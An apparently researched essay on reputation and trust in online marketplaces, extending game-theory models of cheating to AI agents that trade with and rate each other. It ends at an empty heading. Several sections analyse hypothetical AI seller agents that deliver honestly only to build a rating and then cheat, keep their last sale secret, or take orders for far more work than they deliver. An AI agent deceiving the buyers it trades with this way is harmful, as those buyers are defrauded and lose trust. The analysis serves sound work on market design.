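# Reputation among AI agents and the incentive to cheat once a rating is valuable

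## How ratings support trust between strangers

A reputation system is a public record of how traders have behaved, for people who may deal with them later. Online marketplaces such as eBay, Airbnb and Uber depend on these systems because most of their users have never met and many pay before they can inspect what they are buying. After a sale, the buyer may give the seller a mark, and the marketplace combines these marks into a rating on the seller's account. The seller's reputation is what trading partners expect of it, given the rating and whatever else they know of its history. Since 2025, developers have begun to build similar systems for AI agents, which are programs that buy and sell on somebody's behalf and that other programs may rate. The economic theory is much older and starts with a single sale between two strangers.

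### A single sale

The buyer pays before finding out whether the seller will deliver what it promised. In the most blatant form of cheating, which Tadelis describes in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, the seller keeps the money and ships nothing. A milder form is to ship something worse than described. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines this form in a simulated market where language models trade. A high-quality product sells for 8, costs the seller 4 to make and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality product costs 2 to make and is worth 4 to the buyer, but a seller who describes it as high quality still receives 8.

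| | Price paid | Seller's cost | Seller's profit | Worth to buyer | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sale | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Dishonest sale | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | −4 |

If a buyer and seller will never deal again and nobody else will hear about the sale, a seller who cares only about profit will cheat, because cheating earns 6 and an honest sale earns only 4. A buyer who foresees this stays away, so both get nothing instead of the 4 each would have gained from an honest sale.

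The buyer's difficulty comes from hidden action and hidden type. Hidden action means that the buyer cannot see, when paying, what the seller will do afterwards. Hidden type means that the buyer does not know whether the seller is able to deliver, or whether it would do so when cheating is more profitable. Tadelis gives the example of an Airbnb host, who may know that the flat has a defect (type) or may skimp on the cleaning between guests (action). Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, describes the same distinction as expecting an agent "to do something" and believing it "to be something". He prefers to call the first "trust" and the second "reputation", though he grants that other authors use "reputation" for both.

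Hidden type explains why anyone buys in a one-off sale. Suppose a share p of sellers is honest by character and the rest cheat. A buyer then gains 4p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive if more than half of sellers are honest. In Tadelis's version, where a cheated buyer loses the whole price, the share has to reach 60 percent. If the share is too low, nobody buys, and honest sellers lose their business too.

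### Why a future changes the choice

Now suppose the seller expects one sale a month for as long as buyers keep coming. Economists weigh later profit against profit today with a discount factor, β, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a trader gives to profit one period away. It reflects both impatience and the chance that trade stops. A seller who values a dollar next month at 95 cents today, and who sees an 80 percent chance of still being in business by then, has a β of 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76.

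An honest seller earns 4 now, 4 next month (worth 4β today), 4 the month after (worth 4β²), and so on. The sum of that series is 4/(1 − β). Suppose also that one dishonest sale ends all later trade, so that the cheat earns 6 once and then nothing. Honesty pays when

4/(1 − β) ≥ 6, which is the same as β ≥ 1/3.

Subtracting the honest profit on the current sale from both sides leaves two quantities to compare. The continuation value is the discounted profit from all later honest sales, here 4β/(1 − β). The one-time gain is the extra profit from cheating now, here 6 − 4 = 2. The two are equal at β = 1/3. At β = 0.5 the continuation value is 4, which gives the seller a clear reason to deliver, and at β = 0.9 it is 36. At β = 0.2 it is only 1, so the seller cheats.

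Cabral derives a condition of the same form for a seller whose working product is worth 1 to the buyer and costs e in effort. Honesty earns the seller (1 − e)/(1 − β) and cheating earns 1, so the discount factor β must be larger than e for the seller to stay honest. He also points out that the repeated game has a second solution, in which the traders repeat the one-off result forever. If buyers expect low quality, they will not pay for high quality, so the seller has no future business to protect and delivers low quality. A β above 1/3 therefore makes honest trade possible but does not guarantee it.

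The threshold of 1/3 also depends on the assumption that a seller that cheats loses its later sales, which is not true in the market the payoffs come from. Lei and colleagues gave their simulated buyers so much money that every listed product sold, whatever the seller's rating, so a profit-maximising seller cheats at any β.

### What a rating adds

The threat of losing future buyers deters cheating only if those buyers learn about it. Without a public record, only the cheated buyer knows, so the seller risks only that buyer's later purchases, which are worth very little on large marketplaces. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas 2003) cites early eBay data in which 89 percent of buyer-seller pairs traded exactly once in five months. If the chance of another sale to the same buyer is one in ten, β for that relationship is at most 0.1 and its continuation value is about 0.44, much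 less than the extra 2 the seller gets by cheating.

A rating lets strangers punish a seller for what it did to someone else. The seller then has to consider every future sale it might make to anyone who reads the record, so its β can be well above 1/3 even if it will never meet the same buyer twice. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, developed the general theory for communities whose members keep changing partners. In one of his examples, cooperation survives although each member knows only their own experience. His broader result is that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label that the community revises systematically. The label can be a reputation, a membership or a licence, and an online rating also qualifies.

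On eBay, according to Tadelis, a buyer has sixty days after a sale to leave a positive, neutral or negative rating. The site shows the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and the percentage of positive ratings over the past twelve months. Ratings are optional, and about 65 percent of buyers left one in 2016.

The threat of losing future trade is weaker when some cheated buyers don't report. In the running example, let r be the chance that a cheated buyer reports the sale, and suppose that one report ends the seller's trade and that unreported cheating has no effect on it. A seller who cheats then loses, on average, r times the continuation value, and the condition for honesty becomes β ≥ 1/(1 + 2r). The threshold is 1/3 when every cheated buyer reports, as before, but rises to about 0.43 when r is 0.65 and about 0.71 when r is 0.2. The reporting rate for bad sales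 may well be lower than the overall 65 percent, since Tadelis reports, from eBay's internal data, three times as many complaints to customer service as negative marks.

A record also gives buyers some information about a seller's hidden type, but it reveals inability more readily than dishonesty. A seller who is unable to deliver will collect bad ratings, and buyers can avoid it. A seller who would cheat if it were profitable, but currently has no incentive to, delivers every time and earns the same rating as a seller who is honest by character. Tadelis builds his argument on this imitation, in which the opportunistic seller behaves well early on so that buyers will mistake it for the honest type. As the incentive to behave well works better, a spotless record therefore reveals less about what the seller would do without that incentive.

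### Two ways for the incentive to fail

The comparison between continuation value and one-time gain can go wrong on either side.

Future sales may be worth too little to the seller to keep it honest. In the example, this happens when β is below 1/3, whether because the seller is impatient, the marketplace may close, or the seller plans to leave. A seller making its last sale has a continuation value of zero, so even a gain of 2 is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If everyone knows in advance which sale is the last, the problem can spread to earlier sales by a line of reasoning called backward induction.

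A seller may also cheat because the one-time gain has grown too large, even if the future is no shorter than before. Suppose a seller has a β of 0.5 and its later trade is worth 4. It stays honest on an ordinary sale. If an order then arrives for ten units instead of the usual one, cheating on it brings an extra 20. Later trade is still worth only 4, so the seller cheats. It would need a β of at least 5/6 to stay honest on this order.

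The threshold rises here because this order is large relative to the ones that will follow. If every later order were also for ten units, the continuation value would be ten times larger and the threshold would go back to 1/3. Cabral shows both effects with a borrower who can repay a loan or run off with it. Making every loan smaller does not help a lender whose borrower is too impatient, because the temptation and the future profit shrink together. Variation in the profit from honest borrowing does matter. Suppose that honest borrowing earns 0.5 per dollar lent and running off with the money earns 1. Repayment then requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the honest profit varies between 0.3 and 0.7 with the same average, the requirement rises to about 0.58, because the borrower must be willing to repay even when repaying earns least.

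Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) note in *Tempting the Agent* that a better and longer record brings a seller more and larger business, which raises both the continuation value and the amount the seller could take at once. Which of the two rises faster depends on the market.

The remedies also differ. Capping the size of orders limits how much a seller can gain by cheating once, but it doesn't deter a seller that is about to leave the market, because that seller has no future sales to lose and any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

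### When the seller is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over several steps and acts on systems outside itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says such systems can now do things such as make purchases, send emails and run code with some autonomy. Gatta and colleagues describe markets in which agents hire each other for specialised tasks, buy data or computing power, or pass on part of a job.

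Suppose a firm's agent has to summarise some contracts written in Portuguese. It chooses a translation agent from a public list, partly based on its rating, pays it, receives the text, checks what it can and posts a score, which the next customer's agent will read. Agents can hire, pay and rate one another this way without a person having to look at any of the steps. Payment protocols and agent registries meant for such dealings have appeared since 2025. The translation agent may have used a careful and expensive process, or a cheap one that it advertised as the expensive one, and the payoffs in the table apply here unchanged.

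AI agents do change who the seller is. When a private person sells a camera on eBay, the same person decides what to ship, keeps the money and gets any bad rating. With an AI agent, these three roles belong to three different things.

The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and receives its profit. The model is the trained system that produces the agent's decisions, and the operator often rents it from another company. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes the operator, who builds and deploys the agent, from the model's vendor, who sees the requests that reach its own servers but not what the agent does elsewhere. The rated identity is the marketplace or registry entry to which the scores attach.

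Each of the three can change while the others stay the same. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a personal agent that moves from a laptop to a server and switches models, but that its user still treats as the same agent. If such an agent had a rating, people would judge the new model by scores earned with the old one, because the hidden type would have changed without any change in the record. As a remedy, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers signal material changes to a model, such as further training, and that these changes trigger a fresh check of the agent's credentials.

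According to *AI Identity* (2026), one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. If they all trade under one rated identity, a fault or a dishonest instruction could affect many buyers before the first bad score appears. One operator could also run many identities that look unrelated.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the problem of connecting an AI's actions to its human principals "thin" identity. Gatta and colleagues make a related distinction between protocol identity, a lasting identifier in a registry, and economic identity, which would lead back to someone who can bear the consequences. The registry standard they examine supplies only protocol identity.

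The operator receives the 4 or the 6, but the bad score lands on the rated identity, so the threat of lost trade deters the operator only if abandoning that identity would mean a large loss. The model produces the decision to deliver or cheat, under the operator's instructions. It might deliver honestly when cheating would earn the operator more, because of how its developer trained it, or it might cheat when honesty would earn more. The operator profits more from honesty when β ≥ 1/3, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models act accordingly.

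## Theory: what a known last exchange does to trust

The condition β ≥ 1/3 assumes that the chance of another sale is the same after every sale. But some trade follows a fixed schedule. If a contract covers twenty deliveries, or a marketplace announces its closing date, buyers and seller can count how many sales remain.

### Reasoning back from the last sale

The seller in the running example earns 4 on an honest sale and 6 on a dishonest one. Suppose it can make exactly twenty sales, each to a new buyer. Everyone knows the number of sales, the payoffs, and that the seller cares only about profit, and each buyer sees how all the earlier sales turned out. Backward induction solves such a game from the last move to the first.

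In sale 20 the seller has no later trade to protect, so it would cheat. The buyer foresees this and stays away. Because the last buyer will refuse whatever happens in sale 19, honesty in that sale would cost the seller 2 and bring it nothing. The seller would cheat there too, so buyer 19 also stays away. That leaves the seller with no later trade to protect in sale 18, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to sale 1. Nobody buys anything, although twenty honest sales would have earned the seller 80 and the buyers a total of 80.

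The argument works equally well for a thousand sales. The seller's patience makes no difference either, because there is no later profit to discount.

### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten published the best-known example of this reasoning in 1978. A chain store has branches in a series of towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) set the rival's payoff at 0 if it stays out, *b* (between 0 and 1) if the chain shares the market, and *b* − 1 if there is a price war. The chain's payoff is *a* (more than 1) if the rival stays out, 0 if the chain shares the market, and −1 if it fights.

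In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it will share the market, and the last rival will enter whatever happened before. A fight in the second-last town therefore gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though common sense suggests that it should fight the first few to frighten off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still be certain that it would not fight again.

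Selten accepted the proof, but in a passage quoted in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023), he writes that in the chain's place he would still try to deter the rivals. In his experience, mathematically trained people saw that the induction was valid, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". He concluded that people decide at several levels of reasoning, and that understanding a proof at one level does not determine what they do.

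In 1981, Rosenthal proposed a different solution, in which each player assigns its own probabilities to what the others will do later and then chooses as if facing a one-person decision. A chain store that thinks early fights will probably scare rivals should then fight. Kreps and Wilson object that these probabilities are ad hoc, since nothing in the game explains why rivals would be scared.

According to Trockel (1986), the debate is about whether the chain store's threat is credible. A seller's promise to deliver honestly in the last sale is open to the same doubt, because the seller will have no incentive to keep it when the time comes.

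### A small chance that the seller is honest

Three papers from 1982 keep backward induction but drop the assumption that each side is certain of the other's motives. In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals believe the chain might enjoy fighting, while in Milgrom and Roberts's they believe it might follow a fixed rule of always fighting. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) covers a game in which both players can cheat. In all three papers, a player without the unusual trait gains by pretending to have it until few rounds are left.

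In the running example, the equivalent of the chain that enjoys fighting is a seller that is honest by character and always delivers. A strategic seller only maximises profit. The buyers' belief, p, is the probability they give to the seller being honest by character, and they revise it after each sale by Bayes' rule. One dishonest sale proves that the seller is strategic, so by backward induction nobody buys again. To keep the sums short, let β be 1 for now.

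The buyer needs the probability of honest delivery to be at least 1/2, as in a one-off sale. With one sale left, a strategic seller cheats, so that probability is just p, and the buyer buys only if p ≥ 1/2.

With two sales left and p below 1/2, the strategic seller must randomize between delivering and cheating. If it always delivered, the last buyer would learn nothing from a delivery, p would stay below 1/2, and the last buyer would refuse, so the seller would have given up 2 for nothing. If it always cheated, a delivery would prove the seller honest and the last buyer would buy. The strategic seller could then earn 4 + 6 = 10 by delivering now and cheating next time, instead of 6 by cheating now.

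The seller therefore has to randomise. It delivers honestly with a probability s that lifts the last buyer's belief to exactly 1/2, where that buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying. Bayes' rule gives

p / (p + (1 − p)s) = 1/2, so s = p/(1 − p).

The overall chance of honest delivery with two sales left is p + (1 − p)s, which equals 2p. The buyer accepts if 2p ≥ 1/2, which means p ≥ 1/4.

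Each additional sale halves the requirement again. With n sales left, a seller whose buyers are not yet convinced randomises so that an honest delivery lifts the belief to the level the next buyer needs, (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance of honest delivery is then p divided by (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, and this is at least 1/2 when

p ≥ (1/2)ⁿ.

Kreps and Wilson find the threshold bⁿ for the chain store, which is the same rule with b = 1/2.

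Buyers at the threshold also have to randomise, since otherwise the seller would not be indifferent between cheating and delivering. Let x be the chance that the next buyer buys. Cheating now earns 6. Delivering now earns 4, plus 6 with probability x, because a strategic seller that reaches the next sale can cheat there. These payoffs are equal when x = 1/3.

If buyers start with a belief of 1 percent, they always buy until seven sales are left, since (1/2)⁷ is about 0.8 percent and (1/2)⁶ is about 1.6 percent. The table shows a seller that has delivered honestly every time so far.

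| Sales left | Buyers' belief that the seller is honest by character | Chance that the buyer buys | Chance that a strategic seller delivers | Overall chance of honest delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 1% | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
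| 1 | 50% | 33% | 0% | 50% |

The last seven sales are risky however long the game is, so the first 13 are safe in a game of twenty and the first 993 in a game of a thousand. A much smaller belief lengthens the risky stretch only slightly, to ten sales at one chance in a thousand and twenty at one in a million. Milgrom and Roberts find a similar pattern in a richer model. If rivals have an alternative worth at least three quarters of what an unopposed entry would earn, a chain that always fights will face at most four entries when the initial doubt is one in a thousand, and at most nine when it is one in a million.

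A rival who doubts that the chain store will fight enters, which gives the chain a chance to fight and restore its reputation. In the market, a buyer who doubts the seller walks away, so the seller gets no such chance. Trade then stops for good, even if the seller is honest, because belief in the seller's honesty stays the same while the next buyer requires it to be twice as high. In the table, the last sale takes place only if six buyers in a row agree to buy, each with probability 1/3, which happens once in 729 games.

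### Why the best-trusted seller cheats last

If buyers start with a belief of 60 percent, which is above 1/2, they buy every time, including the last. A strategic seller does best by delivering nineteen times and cheating in sale 20, which earns it 19 × 4 + 6 = 82. Cheating in the first sale would earn it only 6. With a starting belief of 1 percent, its expected total is 13 × 4 + 6 = 58. Each doubling of the starting belief, until it passes 1/2, adds roughly one more honest sale before the seller's incentive to imitate weakens.

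The last buyer learns nothing from the nineteen honest deliveries, because both kinds of seller would have made them. It still puts the chance that the seller is honest at 60 percent, and it buys because the average gain, 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, is positive. If the seller is strategic, the buyer loses 4, even though the account had no complaints.

The same reasoning holds with discounting if the seller is reasonably patient. Waiting one more sale before cheating means earning 4 now and 6 later instead of 6 now, which is worthwhile if 4 + 6β ≥ 6, or β ≥ 1/3. This is the same threshold as in the endless game. Below it, a strategic seller cheats the first buyer it meets, so buyers trade only if p is at least 1/2 from the start. Kreps and Wilson likewise find that a sufficiently impatient chain store does not fight the first entrant.

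### When both sides can cheat

In the running example, only the seller can cheat. When two agents swap datasets, either could send worthless data. This is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Backward induction again leads to cheating in every round.

Kreps and colleagues suppose that one player might be committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. They prove that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game, but this limit can be high. For example, suppose the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual cheating, 1.5 for cheating a cooperator and −1 for being cheated. If the chance of a tit-for-tat player is 1 percent, their guarantee that a strategic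 player imitates tit-for-tat holds only while more than 702 rounds remain. They say that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may continue well past that point.

The kind of doubt also matters. If the only doubt is whether one player might enjoy mutual cooperation, cheating throughout is still the only solution. This kind of doubt makes cooperation possible only if each player has it about the other, and even then there is still a solution with little cooperation.

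### Random ends and ends known to one side

If trade stops at random, with the same chance after every sale, no sale is known to be the last, so backward induction cannot start. The chance of stopping only lowers β. If that chance is 60 percent, a seller who values next month's dollar at 95 cents has a β of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. This is above 1/3, so honest trade is possible even though the seller expects, on average, less than one further sale. By contrast, a market known to last exactly a thousand sales cannot support any honest trade if buyers are certain that the seller is strategic.

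Honest trade is still only one possible outcome, as in Cabral's repeated game. Milgrom and Roberts show that an endless version of the chain-store game has infinitely many solutions, including one where the chain always fights and one where it never does.

The chance of stopping also has to stay low enough to sustain trust. Suppose either side can cancel a contract at any time, but it must expire by 31 December. The date of the last sale is random, but a sale on 31 December would certainly be the last, so backward induction can begin there. The same happens if the chance of a further sale will eventually drop so far that β stays below 1/3. Trust fails from that date on, so the sale just before it is in effect the last one, and backward induction can begin from that sale.

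Trade can continue normally when only the seller knows which sale is the last. Suppose each sale has a 10 percent chance of being the last, and the seller learns this before delivering while the buyer does not. A strategic seller delivers every time except the last. The buyer expects honest delivery with probability 0.9 and an average gain of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2, so it buys. The final buyer loses 4 without warning. The seller would gain nothing from learning the date earlier, since it would still prefer to wait until the last sale to cheat. But it has a strong reason to keep the date secret, because buyers who knew it could start reasoning backwards.

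If only the buyer knows that a sale is the last, the seller still expects later trade and delivers as usual.

Both sides may also know a fact without being sure that the other knows it. Economists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Milgrom and Roberts construct an example with a chain and two rivals who may enter one after the other. All three know that fighting costs the chain money, but the chain does not know whether the second rival knows this. The chain would therefore fight the first rival at a cost of 0.2, for an even chance of keeping out the second and earning 1. Its expected profit is 0.3, compared with 0 from sharing. The first rival foresees the fight and stays out, although it knows that the chain would rather not fight.

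*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. So an end date that both agents could work out from their own records need not have the same effect as one announced to both.

### Ends that an AI agent may foresee

An AI agent can often foresee the end of its exchanges, for instance from its instructions or remaining budget. That end removes the operator's reason to be honest only if the trade that depends on the rated identity ends too.

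Suppose a translation agent is working on the last of twelve documents in a contract. Other customers will read the score for that document, so honest delivery is still in the operator's interest if later honest trade with them is worth more than 2 to the operator today. The operator loses this reason to be honest if the customer does not rate the last delivery, or if the operator created the identity for this one contract and will not use it again.

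A budget is less final than a contract because the operator can add to it. If an agent has computing credit for fifty jobs, its operator can buy more, and will want to as long as an honest sale earns 4. The operator therefore still has an incentive to protect the agent's rating at job fifty. An agent told to maximise profit within its budget may ignore this, since under those instructions job fifty is the last exchange. An operator who wants to keep the rating would have to tell the agent what a good rating is worth after the credit runs out.

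The announced retirement of a model comes closest to the known end in the theory, because the vendor can publish the date to everyone at once. However, the operator can connect another model to the same marketplace entry and keep the score, so a bad rating on the retiring model's last job would reduce the new model's trade. The retirement is a real end only if the operator stops trading or the registry resets the score when the model changes. Resetting the score would give buyers more accurate information about the new model, but it would also make the last job before each announced retirement a known last exchange.

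An operator that plans to leave the market does lose this incentive, and it may be the only one who knows it is leaving. As described above, the final buyer then loses without warning. A possible exception is an operator whose identity someone else can take over. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), reading notes on David Kreps's essay about corporate culture, credits him with separating the identity that carries a reputation from the person or firm behind it, so that the reputation can outlast them. If a departing operator could sell an undamaged identity for more than the 2 it would gain by cheating, it would have a reason to deliver honestly even in its last sale.

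The model may treat the end of its task as the end of the game, even when the operator will keep trading for years.

### What buyers have to know and work out

The result for a 1 percent belief assumes sophisticated buyers, who know how many sales remain and understand that a strategic seller delivers honestly precisely because they are watching. Someone who reads a rating as a simple forecast does neither. Suppose that buyers refuse any seller with a bad mark but otherwise expect the past to continue. After nineteen honest deliveries, a common rule of thumb (add one success and one failure to the record) puts the chance of another at 20/21, or 95 percent. The last buyer then expects to gain about 3.6. If only 1 percent of sellers are honest by character, that buyer actually loses 3.92 on average, because every strategic seller cheats on the last sale. A strategic seller earns 82 from such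 buyers, compared with 58 from buyers who update correctly.

Buyers who extrapolate therefore keep trade going for longer, but the last buyer bears all the risk. Buyers who reason correctly spread the risk over the last seven sales, but they stop buying early, so honest sellers lose sales too.

Another assumption of the models is that a single dishonest sale destroys a reputation completely. Kreps and Wilson admit that they "loaded the deck" with this assumption, and suggest that a reputation is more powerful the more easily it breaks. In a real market, an honest seller sometimes disappoints a buyer by accident. One bad rating is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and the threat of losing a reputation gives dishonest sellers less reason to imitate honest ones.

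The 1 percent is also hard to justify. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst could derive almost any behaviour by choosing the right small doubt, and they note that game theory provides no rule for choosing it. For an AI seller, the relevant probability is the chance that it would deliver even when its operator would profit from cheating and had told it to maximise profit. Evidence about how a developer trained the model could raise that probability, but it would be lower if the operator could override the training.

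Selten's explanation and the 1982 models also differ on whether better reasoners would trust each other less. Kaneko and Ishikawa develop a view close to Selten's for a game in which two players take turns either to continue, which enlarges the joint payoff, or to stop and take the larger share. In their theory, players who cannot finely compare distant payoffs continue out of inertia, and the game runs almost to its end if even one player has this limit. If both have high cognitive ability, the first player stops at once, as backward induction predicts. This implies that more capable agents would trust each other less when the end is known. In the 1982 models, everyone reasons perfectly and trust still lasts until near the end, as long as some doubt remains about the seller's character.

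## Theory: when a higher rating makes cheating more attractive

Nearly every sale in the running example has been for a single unit. If a better rating also brings larger jobs, it can make both cheating and honesty more attractive.

### Paying a seller to stay honest

The classic argument that a good reputation protects customers depends on price. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) consider a firm whose promises no court will enforce. If it cheats one customer, all of them hear about it and stop buying, and the firm cannot return to the industry under a new name. Even so, the firm cheats if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because it makes no profit on later sales and so loses nothing when its customers leave.

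The firm delivers only if its price is far enough above the costs it would save by closing down. In the running example, high quality costs the seller 4 and low quality costs 2, so cheating saves 2. If the price is P, the seller stays honest when

β(P − 4)/(1 − β) ≥ 2, which is the same as P ≥ 4 + 2(1 − β)/β.

The lowest price that keeps the seller honest is 4.22 at β = 0.9 and 6 at β = 0.5. At β = 1/3 it is 8, the price in the original example. Economists call the gap between this price and the cost a price premium.

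Customers pay the premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". Customers in their model know the production costs, so they refuse any offer below the lowest safe price. At β = 0.9, a seller that asked 4.10 would get no orders, because it would gain more from cheating at that price than from keeping its customers. The premium can also be too high to be worth paying. At β = 1/4, the safe price is 10, which leaves the buyer a gain of 2. The buyer would gain the same amount from a low-quality product sold openly at its cost of 2. If the seller is less patient than this, the buyer does better with the low-quality product.

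The premium may only repay what a seller spent to build its reputation. Carl Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats it as the return on that investment. Buyers do not yet trust a new seller, so they pay only the low-quality price of 2. To earn a good name, the seller must still deliver a product that costs 4 to make. At β = 0.9, the later premium of 0.22 per sale is worth the 2 that the seller lost at the start, so later customers pay for the discount that early customers received.

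In Klein and Leffler's version, competing firms spend the expected premium on things that lose their value along with the firm's name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. This spending works like collateral, and production equipment can do the same. A firm that buys a machine it could not easily resell has more to lose than one that rents by the month, so its customers can trust it at a lower price. By this reasoning, the operator of an AI agent may offer customers very little collateral. If it rents both its model and its computing power, it can move them to another identity the next day and lose only the rating.

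### A seller that can take many orders at once

A premium also raises the profit from cheating, because the cheat collects the higher price too. Klein and Leffler show that some price will still deter cheating unless a cheating firm can expand its output enormously. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the increase would have to be more than twenty times the firm's normal output.

In the running example, suppose the seller normally fills one order a month but could accept k orders at once and cheat on all of them. It stays honest when

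(P − 4)/(1 − β) ≥ k(P − 2).

At β = 0.9, the price must be at least 6 if k is 5, and at least 12, the product's full value to the buyer, if k is 8. If k is 10 or more, no price works, because each extra dollar of price adds 10 dollars to the value of honest trade and at least 10 to the proceeds of cheating.

Klein and Leffler considered such cases exceptional, because most producers' costs rise steeply when they try to multiply their output. They expected the premium to fail where low-quality units cost almost nothing to make, as with money, which is why governments usually supply it. An AI agent can come close to this case if its operator can start thousands of copies in an hour and the marketplace does not limit open orders. The operator can then collect payment for far more work than the agent has ever delivered.

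### A model in which the rating sets the size of the business

Here k depends on the seller's capacity, not on its reputation. Gatta and colleagues link k to reputation in a model where the agent's rating determines how much customers entrust to it.

The agent's rating level, F, is its average score, from 0 to 1. The depth of its record, M, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much recent evidence supports that score. F and M determine the business volume v(F, M), the value of the activity that customers entrust to the agent in one period. Volume rises with both and is zero if either is zero. In the baseline version, v = √(F × M), so an agent with a perfect score and a depth of 0.25 handles half of the maximum volume.

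In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee f on each unit of volume and chooses an effort level q, which costs c(q) and produces a score s(q). The new rating level is (1 − λ)F + λs(q), where λ is the weight of the latest score. The depth of the record changes similarly, with a weight ρ on current activity.

If the agent cheats, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays a re-entry cost K, and starts again with a poor rating and a short record that bring it only a small volume, v₀. Rating exploitation, which economists also call milking, means building up a good rating to cheat the customers who rely on it.

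To find the agent's best choice, Gatta and colleagues use a Bellman equation, which values a position by the best choice available there, including the value of the position that follows. The value V of having rating level F and depth M is the larger of these two amounts:

Cheating: θv(F, M) − K + βV(after the reset)

Honesty: fv(F, M) + the highest possible value of [βV(next period) − c(q)]

V appears on both sides of the equation because the agent faces the same kind of choice in every period. Gatta and colleagues prove that exactly one function V satisfies it. They also prove that V never falls when the rating or the depth rises, which is the sense in which a good rating is an asset.

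The temptation function, Δ, is the cheating amount minus the honest amount. The agent cheats when Δ is positive. A better rating raises Δ by increasing the volume the agent can seize, but it also lowers Δ by making later honest trade more valuable.

The model applies, whether or not AI is involved, wherever a rating attracts future business, a single act of cheating can bring in a large enough sum, and the cheater can cheaply replace its identity.

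### When temptation rises with the rating

The comparison becomes simple when single interactions barely move the rating. In the limiting case, λ and ρ are zero, so an honest agent keeps the same volume forever. Effort would not change its scores, so it spends nothing on effort. Honest work is then worth fv/(1 − β). Without a stake (a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats), temptation rises with the rating if

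θ(1 − β) > f

and falls with the rating if θ(1 − β) is below f. For each additional unit of volume, the cheat gains θ once and the honest agent gains f in every period, which adds up to f/(1 − β).

The critical value of β is therefore 1 − f/θ, or 1 − 4/6 = 1/3 in the running example. Gatta and colleagues' baseline sets θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06, so a cheat takes almost twelve times the fee and the critical β is about 0.914. A seller that can only skimp on quality gains much less from cheating than an agent that holds its customers' money and earns a small commission.

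The baseline also has a re-entry cost of 0.05 and a reset volume of 0.01. The table shows the results for a small agent and for one at the maximum volume of 1, calculated from Gatta and colleagues' formula for the limiting case.

| β | Volume | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 | Honesty |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 | Cheating |
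| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.101 | Honesty |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.200 | 0.661 | Honesty |

At β = 0.9, the volume at which cheating begins to pay is

[(1 − β)K − βfv₀] / [θ(1 − β) − f] = 0.00446/0.01, or about 0.45.

Below that volume, the agent would seize too little to cover the re-entry cost and the lost fees. At β = 0.95, θ(1 − β) is 0.035, which is less than the fee, so cheating is unprofitable at any volume.

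A customer cannot tell from the score alone whether an agent is past this limit. At β = 0.9, an agent with a perfect score and a depth of 0.1 has a volume of 0.32 and stays honest. An agent with the same score but a longer record, at a depth of 0.5, has a volume of 0.71 and cheats, even though customers usually find a longer record reassuring.

Whether temptation rises with the rating does not determine whether an agent cheats. Suppose β is 0.95 but re-entry is free. Temptation still falls as the rating rises, so a high rating protects customers in this market. But agents with a volume below about 0.27 now cheat, because they have little business to lose and can start again.

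The incentive to cheat also depends heavily on how the extra business arrives. A rating that brings more jobs one after another strengthens the reason to be honest, while one that brings larger sums at the same time may weaken it. In the model, an agent can seize a share of a whole period's volume at once. Suppose instead that the volume of 1 consists of five jobs of 0.2, and that each customer pays, receives the work and posts a score before the next job starts. At β = 0.9, the agent could then seize 0.14 from one job, but would put honest trade worth about 0.6 at risk.

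### Ratings that move

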